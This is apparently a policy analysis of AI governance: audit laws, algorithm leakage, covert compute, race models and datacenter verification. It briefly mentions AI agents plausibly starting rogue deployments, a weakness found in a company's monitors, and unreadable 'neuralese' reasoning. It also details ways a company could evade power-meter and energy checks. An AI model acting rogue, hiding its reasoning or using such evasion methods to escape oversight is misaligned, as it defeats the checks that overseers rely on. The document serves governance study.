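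The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. In return, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Several AI safety groups opposed it, including Americans for Responsible Innovation. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. Tam found that no federal bill requiring audits had passed by late November.

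The White House accord has moved faster because it doesn't need Congress. Its signatories are due to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later.

The accord's audits should start about a year before the ones Illinois requires, but a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. The public also learns less from them, because the reports go to the company's own board, while Illinois requires a redacted version to be posted online.

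### Whether readers can check the conclusions

The main criticism of these laws is that a company can report a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A company might write that its model showed no serious ability in tests to help someone make a biological weapon. Readers might not learn which questions the company asked, how hard it tried to get dangerous answers, or what score it would have found alarming. Without those details, a scientist who doubted the result couldn't run the same test.

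METR's work at AI companies suggests that this missing evidence matters. METR drew firmer conclusions about rogue AI agents because it had private information, and its researcher found a weakness in Anthropic's monitors by working inside the company.

The ban on misleading statements does little about honest mistakes. A company isn't liable for a false statement about catastrophic risk if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The ban is more useful against a company that knows about a danger and denies it, if someone can prove it knew.

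Employees might supply that proof. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none of its own. SB 53's specific protections don't cover warnings to journalists or outside scientists, and public records laws don't give people access to the warnings officials receive, so an employee can help the state catch a false report while the public continues to believe it.

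Reports made to a state may also fail to reach the federal government. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, told Transformer that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. California's system of confidential summaries would not automatically have informed federal officials.

SB 53 would be even less useful for a national project of the kind Harris and Harris propose. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A company could therefore have to disclose less to the public as its work became more important to the government.

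### Whether light rules lead to stronger ones

Supporters can accept much of this criticism and still want the laws, because regulators need staff, money and experience before they can use deeper access. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, made this argument for the Great American AI Act, saying that carrying out the bill would begin to build federal institutions the country badly needs, Transformer reports. Waiting for a better bill would delay that work. His case is strongest for a law with licensed auditors, since an office that only files summaries won't learn much about examining a company.

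Among the states, New York offers the best evidence for limited reports required by law. Its new office, which large developers will fund, can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. The New York State Senate text specifically mentions information about what happens after an incident. If the office finds its first summaries too vague, it could demand more detail.

Illinois law will create demand for AI safety auditors, a profession that barely exists. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Companies will need people who understand both auditing and AI safety by 2028, and auditors hired under the White House accord could have a year of practice by then. The same people could later do more demanding audits.

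Some opponents expect the same development and fear it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the June executive order a mistake because he thought its voluntary reviews were a step toward a licensing system. OpenAI took a middle position that month, calling for mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models but not wanting the government to be able to approve or block their release.

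A light law can also get in the way of a stronger one. The Great American AI Act would stop states from tightening their rules on frontier models for three years, and this block might cover New York's office. If Congress then failed to fund the testing centre properly or make the auditors' advice binding, the Act could produce only another set of summaries while preventing states from demanding more.

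## How much algorithms leak, and who gains when they spread

A law that requires only short reports exposes none of a company's training methods, but every wider form of access leaks some. The danger depends on how many leak, how valuable they are, and whether the people who get them have the chips to use them.

### The share of progress that gets out

The AI Futures Project has made a rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak under each regime that allows new research:

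| Regime | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | About 14% |

The group thinks a third of progress would stay inside companies even if they published nearly everything, because some progress is hard to pass on. New architectures and better optimizers (the rules by which training adjusts a model's weights) are easy to copy from a description. But some gains come from huge collections of data or of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and part of that material would stay private even under total research transparency. Other gains come from fitting software to a particular chip, or appear only in very large training runs, so an outsider who reads about them may not be able to use them.

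The figure for filtered transparency matters most to the choice between regimes. It is 70 percent of the figure for full publication, so a project with guards and redacted reports would still lose most of what it would lose by publishing. If the guess is right, filtered transparency gives up a lot of public scrutiny for fairly little secrecy. The tradeoff would look much better if a well-run boundary could hold the leak to 20 percent.

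The group says its members aren't security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are, especially on how long leaks would take. Its percentages don't account for when a method leaks, although a leak after three years does much less harm than one within a week. RAND's workshop can't settle how much would leak, because its experts didn't estimate what share of a company's secrets would escape.

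### What a covert project could gain

To illustrate what these shares might mean, suppose training becomes three times cheaper each year, and so nine times cheaper in two years. Because improvements multiply, a project that learns half of that progress makes its training three times cheaper, not four and a half. The leaked share is therefore an exponent, and a covert project that learns 67 percent of the progress makes its training 9^0.67, or about 4.4, times cheaper.

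| Training gets cheaper each year by | Total after two years | Gain under total research transparency | Gain under filtered transparency | Gain under algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 4.4 times | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | 22 times | 8.7 times | 1.9 times |

In the middle row, a covert project with 500,000 chips could do the work of 2.2 million chips running the old methods if companies published their algorithms, or of 700,000 if they kept everyone inside.

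The first row assumes that governments slow the search for new methods. Full publication would then give a covert project a factor of 1.7, less than filtered transparency would at the faster pace and only a little more than algorithmic security would. This is roughly why the AI Futures Project would limit new algorithms rather than guard them. Undiscovered methods can't leak, and the project considers it extremely difficult to protect known ones from a major state.

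Slowing discovery doesn't by itself favour publication, though, because a government could also slow research while keeping it secret. The covert project would then gain only 1.1 times. The case for publication also requires that it make the slowdown work better or improve regulation in some other way, and the group claims it would do both. Companies would have less reason to look for methods they couldn't keep to themselves, and outsiders would notice anyone who looked anyway. On the table's assumptions, publication would have to help hold progress to about 2.2 times a year to leak no more than filtered transparency does when progress is three times a year.

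In the scenario, the United States and China get most of their improvement from bigger training runs instead of better methods. When they allow new methods, they try to steer companies toward ones that don't spread easily, such as those that need a lot of compute.

A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks publication would have the opposite effect. He argues that AI has advanced mostly because researchers gave their ideas away, as when Google published the transformer and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. He thinks the best way to slow the field is to bar researchers from sharing ideas with one another and penalize those who do. Someone replied that this would have some benefits, but warned that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

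The critic is right that AI progressed very fast while researchers published openly. But when researchers published the transformer, companies could still hope to profit from AI in many other ways, and no government was trying to hold the field back. The history shows that sharing an idea helps people build on it. It is weaker evidence of how much a company would spend on finding the next idea if it had to give that idea away and ask two governments for permission to use it.

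Another participant would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. He thinks this alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. Governments can count chips more easily than ideas. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, worries that a government could use the many chips built under the plan to race if the agreement broke down. The AI Futures Project answers that better algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. If the declared datacenters stayed small while algorithms kept improving, hidden chips would make up a larger share of the world's compute, and each hidden chip would accomplish more. The choice between restricting chips and following Plan A depends on whether one expects the agreement to fail through hidden cheating or an open break.

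### How much a year of progress is worth

The threefold yearly figure is equivalent to the eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. Their data end in 2023, so the figure leaves out most of the recent work on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. It is also an average over many techniques, and those with large effects come at irregular intervals.

The estimated gain is about threefold for an average year, but Harris and Harris report gains of tenfold or more for exceptional ideas. The last row of the table shows what a covert project could gain if the field found an idea like that every year. The higher estimates deserve less weight because they come from interviews and from Harris and Harris's own calculation.

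People also disagree about who can use the gains. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion wrote that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so it helps only those with a lot of compute. He gave no source. If he is even roughly right, a covert project with few chips would gain much less than the table suggests, and publication would mostly help other large companies. Secrecy would also do less to hold back small projects, since they couldn't use most of the methods it protects.

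### The chips, data and people it would still need

A covert project needs chips to run the methods it learns. In one branch of the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the whole world has the equivalent of about 200 million. About half of the world's total is used for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much compute as that research uses.

It would need methods 200 times as efficient to match, on its own chips, what all the declared research datacenters together could do when the deal began. The next table extends the illustration to show how long it would take to learn those methods from leaks alone.

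| Training gets cheaper each year by | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20 years | 28 years | 93 years |
| 3 times | 7 years | 10 years | 34 years |

These numbers fit the group's view that slowing discovery matters more than hiding it. Publication would let a covert project catch up within the decade Plan A is supposed to last if discovery continued at the faster pace, but not at the slower pace, even if companies published nearly everything.

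The table leaves out several things that would help the covert project. It could find methods of its own or get more chips. It also wouldn't have to match all the declared datacenters, because several companies share them and no single training run would use them all. The 500,000 figure may also be low. Another estimate from the group has a median of 1.5 million chips, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them. With that many chips, the seven years would fall to just under six.

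How many chips a government could hide is also uncertain. The group thinks a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes that American officials do their job well.

However, smugglers have already brought many chips into China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so a good deal of direct evidence supports the low estimate.

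The Chinese government may know about these chips, and would have to declare them under a treaty. But the American government has evidently lost track of more chips than the scenario's covert project would need. In the scenario's 2029, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 0.3 percent of the world's total. A treaty that began sooner would start with a larger hidden share. But a member of the group wrote that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began only after AI had automated coding.

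That worry has some theoretical support. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of developing better AI. It finds that these systems might produce far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed number of chips. The chips would limit how many experiments they could run at once, and each new model could take months to train. Forethought thinks the systems could plausibly work around both limits, for example by finding ways to run experiments with less compute.

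If Forethought is right, a covert project might not need to wait for leaks once it had AI that could replace its researchers. It would first have to train that AI or steal its weights. This makes securing weights more urgent than securing algorithms.

Training data would be a smaller obstacle. A covert project could collect much of the text it needed from the internet, but it would have to build its own practice tasks and buy or steal specialised data. It could also use a commercial model to generate some of the data, since consumers would still have access to such models under Plan A.

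Skilled people might be harder to find, and others might notice their absence. Someone has to turn a published method into a system that works on thousands of chips, and a specialist who suddenly stops publishing or leaves a well-known company may attract attention. A state could assign people unknown abroad, but they would have less practice with the largest training runs. Publication would help them learn from code and experiments that they can now only guess at.

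A covert project could be discovered years after it starts, because it has to keep its chips, electricity use and staff hidden the whole time, and any of its employees could report it. The AI Futures Project thinks other countries would very probably find one of this size. In the scenario, those countries are confident by 2040 that none exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and AI that can inspect private records without revealing them. Those technologies don't exist yet, so countries couldn't rely on them in the first years of a deal.

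### How soon someone else has the same idea

Secrecy preserves a lead for less time if other people soon discover the same method independently. DeepSeek's techniques suggest that this sometimes happens, but good measurements of the usual delay are hard to find.

How long outsiders take to rediscover a project's algorithms could matter more than whether the algorithms leak. If a project kept every secret and outsiders needed sixteen months on average to rediscover what it knows, then after two years they would have everything from its first eight months. At threefold progress a year, that is worth about a factor of two, which is more than the 1.4 times that the table gives for algorithmic security.

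Rediscovery also takes chips for experiments. A large rival with its own datacenters might well do it in sixteen months, while a covert project with a few hundred thousand chips could take much longer. Strict secrecy is therefore more useful against a small hidden project than against a national competitor, but only if the competitor also keeps its own discoveries secret and the covert project can't steal from either of them.

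A ban has the same weakness. One participant in the discussion of the plan asked what would stop a secret project from recreating an algorithm that everyone else had agreed not to use. The only obstacle would be that the project had fewer people and chips to find it with. If publication revealed that a method worked before governments banned it, secret projects would find it more easily, because knowing that something is possible is a large part of finding it.

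### What the United States would give up

A covert project is a problem for both governments, but leaks would also help open rivals. Companies in China could use a published American method immediately, in large datacenters they don't need to hide. Cotra adds in *total research transparency would be nice* that compute is another large part of the American lead, and that Plan A would probably shrink this advantage too by regulating competition over compute.

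Another reader of the scenario objected that if everyone stopped at today's best models, China would still catch up to that level, and with all research public, nobody could then build a new lead. If the deal later collapsed, the reader argued, dozens of companies in many countries might create superintelligence, rather than the one or two American companies that might have before.

The group replied that covert projects would move slowly for lack of chips, that it wants to limit new algorithms so that fewer leak, and that by 2040 everyone could be confident there was no hidden project. This reply is reasonable about cheating during the deal, but it doesn't cover what would happen if a government openly left the deal in 2034, when several countries would have large datacenters and the same methods. The group mostly treats the spread of similar companies across countries as a benefit, because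 it makes it harder for any of them to dominate the others.

A better reply to the objection is that China has to get something out of the agreement. As Astral Codex Ten points out, an enforced tie would suit a country that is behind. An American president who insisted on keeping the whole lead would be offering China a treaty that made its defeat permanent. In some formal models of arms competition, the leader shares technology in exchange for restraint. In these models the exchange sometimes works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large, so a leader that waits until it is far ahead or nearly level may no longer be able to make it.

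Others dispute that the lead is worth so much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual argument that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, that people may overestimate the prize, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race as well. If so, the United States probably can't race while China holds back, so it can't decide by comparing that outcome with one in which both hold back.

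If Harris and Harris are right about Chinese spying, publishing the algorithms would give up a smaller lead over China than it appears to, though it would still hand the methods to everyone else. An American official who trusted the companies' security more than Harris and Harris do would have a stronger reason to refuse publication.

### The reward for dangerous research

The effect on racing is harder to predict than the effect on the lead, because companies would change what they work on. The AI Futures Project's main example is neuralese, internal reasoning that nobody can read. Many AI researchers agree that having models reason in readable words helps safety, and that it would be a shame to lose this. Each company still has a reason to experiment with neuralese, since a competitor might develop it first and have a better model.

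An executive may believe her competitors when they say they don't use neuralese today, but still worry that they will start next year. With total research transparency, she would see any serious attempt as soon as it began and could copy it if it worked, so she would lose little by waiting. A competitor would also have less reason to try, because it would give up the ability to monitor its models for an advantage that everyone shared.

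Filtered transparency would leave the reward in place. The auditors might still forbid neuralese, but by then the company would have invested in it and would have better access to the evidence than any outside critic.

The argument is good, but it overstates how much of the reward would vanish. A competitor that copies the method still has to train a new model, which could take months, and the first company can sell its better model in the meantime. The company with the most chips also gains from a method that everyone has, because it can use the method on a larger scale. And a method that makes models cheaper to run saves money even when competitors make the same saving. Publication would reduce the incentive to look for dangerous methods but not eliminate it, so a ban would still be needed.

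Opponents of sharing expect it to speed up companies that are behind. In an online debate about how much American companies should reveal, one participant argued that even publishing internal test results and describing how staff use new models would help competitors a lot. Competitors would learn which research direction was working and could use the results to raise money. Another participant doubted this, saying that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while officials and the public dismiss unofficial reports as hype.

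The same exchange raised the less obvious problem that a rule making every company publish could hurt careful companies the most. Outsiders would most like to see a careful company in front, and ideally information would flow only from reckless companies to careful ones. But a company that spends more on safety may also spend more on security, so it probably has more secrets left to lose. This depends on careful companies being the more secretive ones, which is plausible but unproven.

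It also isn't clear that a wider lead makes a company more careful. A leading company could use the extra time to test its models, or it could continue at full speed to please its investors, in which case helping its competitors would reduce safety only a little. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in this position. Participants in a game could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to the participant's own risk of losing, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

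The researchers had predicted that the level of risk and people's general attitude to risk would affect what they did. The data supported neither prediction. In later, exploratory analysis, they found that participants played more safely when ahead and less safely when behind, and were more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had done so. Because the researchers thought of this analysis after seeing the data, it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. The participants also weren't running AI companies.

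If the pattern is real, sharing methods would have mixed effects. Fewer companies would be far behind, which should make them less desperate, but leaders would no longer feel secure in their lead. Everyone would also quickly see when a competitor started cutting corners, and in the experiment, seeing this encouraged people to do the same. A regulator who also saw it could step in before others followed.

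### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) makes the best-known formal argument against openness. In its simple model, knowing rivals' strength can make disaster more likely even when nobody copies anything.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, between 0 and *μ*, that represents its talent, money and other resources. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

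A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model's three versions, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In each version the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

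Suppose everyone knows everything, the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by *Δ*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, and winning would then be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the runner-up stays behind as long as *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is greater than 1.

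With complete enmity and a gap of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the gap is only 0.2, the chance rises to 80 percent, because the leader accepts more risk to stay ahead of a close rival.

Solving all three versions for two teams with complete enmity, and with every capability between 0 and *μ* equally likely, gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Capability matters about as much as safety (*μ* = 1) | Capability matters much more (*μ* = 10) |
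|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 10% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and others' capabilities. More teams and more enmity can also increase it, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Real companies already have a fair idea of their own capability, so the relevant comparison for transparency is between the last two rows. Learning about the rival makes no difference in the first column, but makes disaster about seven times as likely in the second. A very capable team that knows only its own strength can assume it is well ahead and take full precautions. If it can see its rival, it will sometimes find the rival close behind.

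Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a richer model in which states race to deploy a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes how revealing capabilities may lead rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or to cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. Publishing test scores could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are.

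The original model is dangerous partly because the slightest edge wins with certainty, so a team can gain the whole prize by giving up a tiny amount of safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a smoother rule for two countries. If both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms, *Δ* is the lead and *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if *σ* is 0.1 but only 55 percent if *σ* is 1. The advantage a country gets from racing while its rival pauses is also a tenth as large at the higher *σ*. So if nobody knows which methods will lead to superintelligence, a small lead is worth less, and there is less to gain from cutting corners to keep it.

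Timing and the victims of an accident also matter. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with a set number of development steps, small or large, in which only developers who skip precautions risk disaster. A developer who takes precautions half the time therefore runs half the risk. This fits an accident that ruins one company better than a loss of control that harms everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay before rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities, but it assumes that those capabilities create risk only after the same delay. METR found that agents inside companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which suggests that the risk may come sooner.

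None of these results applies directly to Plan A, because the plan changes more than what rivals know. Total research transparency would also share methods, which would narrow the gaps between companies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two equal teams that know they are equal and feel any enmity choose no safety, so disaster is certain. This is a serious warning for a company considering publishing its methods on its own while the race continues, because it would lose its lead and the prize for finishing first would be as large as before.

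But the teams in that model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another. A government that can see a team cutting corners can order it to stop. If the two governments reliably enforce a ceiling on capabilities, no team can win by going faster, so knowing that a rival is close no longer gives anyone a reason to take risks. If they enforce it badly, publishing algorithms narrows the gap between the companies and leaves them racing. The case for sharing algorithms therefore depends on enforcement much more than the case for showing governments how companies use their chips does. Showing governments chip use helps with enforcement and needn't reveal any methods.

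What a company shares matters too. In a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom separated openness about safety techniques and goals, which he thought plausibly good in both the short and the long run, from openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities. The second kind could tighten competition just as advanced AI arrives, until nobody could take a precaution that caused any delay without falling behind. A company could publish its safety methods today and keep the rest private, but it would often have trouble telling the two apart. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

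## Whether datacenters can be checked without revealing algorithms

A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a model could ask to read the rival's code, but its inspectors would then learn the rival's methods. If inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing without seeing the code, a country could prove that it was following an agreement and still keep its algorithms secret. Inspectors can come close to this for simple questions, such as how many chips a building holds, but they have much more trouble finding out whether a training run uses a forbidden technique.

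### What arms control inspectors had to avoid seeing

Countries had this problem with weapons long before AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that they give the inspecting country a military advantage. Sometimes no inspection can meet both requirements, and countries keep building weapons even though a deal would leave them all better off.

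In their model, one country decides whether to arm secretly while another watches. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the two countries together gain from a deal, *G* is what the cheater gains by succeeding, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

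Suppose λ is 10 percent, *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 0.5, and δ is almost 1. The deal can hold if the chance of detection is at least 17 percent in each period. If success is worth 60 instead of 30, the chance must be at least 50 percent. If success is worth more than 105, even certain detection isn't enough, because the cheater might succeed before anyone can respond. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value success that highly.

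Inspectors raise the chance of detecting violations, but what they see may also help their own government in a conflict. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. Inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived and question the office that ran his personal security and hid the weapons programs. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons. They could make the same mistake about an AI company that refused an inspection only to protect its algorithms.

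Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see one under construction. They failed to limit military aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers and nobody wanted foreign inspectors looking around. A very large datacenter resembles both, because spies can find it but can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a model or answering customers.

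The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They settled for narrower inspections and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

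Chemical inspectors use a similar approach called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a country may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and let inspectors test samples only for the presence of listed chemicals. Inspectors may choose a certain number of buildings at random. If the country restricts their access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it isn't cheating. Routine checks are simpler. According to the UK government's guidance to companies, the country declares its relevant chemical plants every year and international inspectors visit some of them.

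Managed access would need some changes for AI. A chemical plant may have residues on its equipment, but a datacenter's operator can stop a training run and erase its files. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before admitting them to a suspected site, which is enough time to delete the files. Datacenter inspectors would therefore need reliable records from before their visit.

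Datacenter checks might also reveal military secrets that have nothing to do with algorithms. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that information about chips and networks could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which buildings do national security work. Even a record of when chips are busy could show how often a company runs experiments, especially if a rival's AI combined it with satellite images and job advertisements. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) raised the same worry about new monitoring technology in general. Daley wants equipment that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, but he says whether this can work against a major state "remains conjecture".

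### What each check would reveal

The table compares the main ways to check a declared datacenter.

| Check | What it can establish | What inspectors might learn besides | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and counts | How much compute a company has, and where | Total capacity | Yes |
| Site visits | Whether the chips and cables match the declaration | Layout, suppliers, weak points in security | Yes |
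| Power meter | Whether the main workload looks like ordinary training | When the company starts and stops large jobs | Only in simulations |
| Network monitoring | Which data moved in and out, in a form the company can't change later | Amount and timing of traffic | Researchers have published designs |
| Logs of chip activity | How busy the chips were and what kind of work they did | Anything from a workload's size to its code, depending on the log | Partly, but a rival can't yet trust them |
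| Re-running declared work in a sealed facility | Whether the records are true and the work followed the rules | Only the answer, if the facility is secure | Not yet |
| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a stated computation took place | In principle, nothing | Not against a determined cheater |

Counting chips reveals the least about algorithms and needs no new technology. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors can verify the amount and location of compute now or in the near future, and perhaps also how much of it goes to training. A count covers only the chips inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors couldn't rule out well-hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

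Site visits can begin soon after an agreement, but inspectors can make mistakes or turn out to be spies. The Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that personnel-based checks work better as secondary evidence than as the main evidence.

A power meter can show roughly what the chips are doing between visits. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the datacenter's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because customers' requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar to follow the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from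 two power readings a second, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

Inspectors can install such a meter on the cable into the building, so they don't have to trust the company's chips or software. A sensor closer to the chips would give them more detail, but it might also give away the method. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that researchers have worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic field and from its memory traffic. A slow meter outside the building should reveal much less.

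Network equipment can also help distinguish training from inference. When a model answers a question, data passes mostly from its early layers to its later ones, but training also sends corrections back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a network that would let data travel only forward between groups of chips. Such a network would probably need custom equipment, and it isn't clear how easily a company could get around it. According to the same report, spotting training by the number of chips a job uses is unlikely to work, because a company could split one large job into many small ones.

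### How a rival could check the work without seeing it

Harack and colleagues describe a way to answer more detailed questions. As a datacenter works, equipment makes a short digital fingerprint of each piece of code and data. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its fingerprint, but changing the file would change the fingerprint, so the company can't later pass off a more innocent file as the original.

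An inspector then picks some of the records at random. The company encrypts the original files and sends them to a neutral datacenter that both governments have built and inspected. The computers there check the files against the fingerprints, rerun the work, and test whether it followed the rules. The inspector learns the result but never sees the files.

Some AI chips can already make such fingerprints using a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. But the inspecting country has to trust the chip, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Adding new monitoring features to chips would take several years and might require the chip designer's cooperation.

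The alternative is to make the fingerprints on separate equipment attached to the network. This equipment can use older, simpler chips, which rivals could inspect or manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install some of it within months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all traffic in and out of a cluster for later checks, but the gateway is only a schematic design so far.

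The neutral datacenter would be a very attractive target for spies, because one who broke in could steal algorithms from both countries. A government could also write a test whose yes-or-no answers gradually revealed a secret, so each side would want to examine the other's tests.

Software can check compliance with a clear rule, such as a maximum amount of compute. It would be harder to use software to determine whether a new architecture was safe, because experts might disagree even after reading all the evidence. A sealed facility can therefore replace inspectors for some questions, but governments that want to regulate algorithms would still need experts who understand them.

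Cryptographers hope to replace the sealed facility with proofs that a computer did certain work. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves a claim without revealing anything else. Kimpson and colleagues report that a company could use little compute to pass existing proofs of inference with a "hollow" model. Proofs of training depend on the company's cooperation. Even a perfect proof that a company did its declared work wouldn't show that it did nothing else.

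Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify detailed rules about what datacenters compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are fairly pessimistic. For example, they assume that companies can train large models across many small datacenters with little loss of efficiency. They also assume that governments will pay for the equipment and allow it into their datacenters. A treaty signed next year would have to rely mostly on counts, visits and simple meters.

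### Checking a cluster that should only serve customers

Suppose a company declares that a datacenter with 100,000 chips runs only an approved chatbot. Inspectors count the chips, look at the cables, put a meter on the power supply and attach a device that fingerprints the traffic. Later, the company switches most of the chips to training a new model.

If the company doesn't disguise the training, the meter should detect it within minutes. The company could try to hide the rhythm by having its chips do very different amounts of work in each cycle. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most extreme version of this method hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87 percent of the runs.

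In small experiments, training an equally good model with the trick also took 93 to 267 percent more compute. If the same were true of a large run, one that normally took 30 days would take 58 to 110, which would give inspectors more time to notice it.

With a day of readings, the false alarm rate was 0.1 percent. At that rate, one datacenter would have a false alarm about once every three years, but inspectors watching 300 datacenters would get one about every three days. They would need a way to investigate these alarms without reading the company's code each time, especially since other work with a regular rhythm can look like training.

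Inspectors could start by re-running 300 randomly chosen records in the sealed facility. If 1 percent of all records were false, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But this wouldn't find a training run that the company had left out of the records, so inspectors would also have to check whether the recorded work accounted for everything the chips had done.

The power meter is much less useful for that. A company can run its declared work in a way that uses less energy than inspectors expect, then spend the difference on hidden work. If we ignore cooling and other overhead, the energy record allows hidden work equal to this share of the datacenter's capacity:

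*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*r*₃

Here *h* is the share of capacity used by declared work, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the most and least energy a declared operation might take, and *r*₃ is the least a hidden operation might take. Suppose declared work uses half the datacenter's capacity, each declared operation takes between 8 and 12 units of energy, and a hidden one takes 4. The company could then hide half a datacenter's worth of work, if the chips had enough free time.

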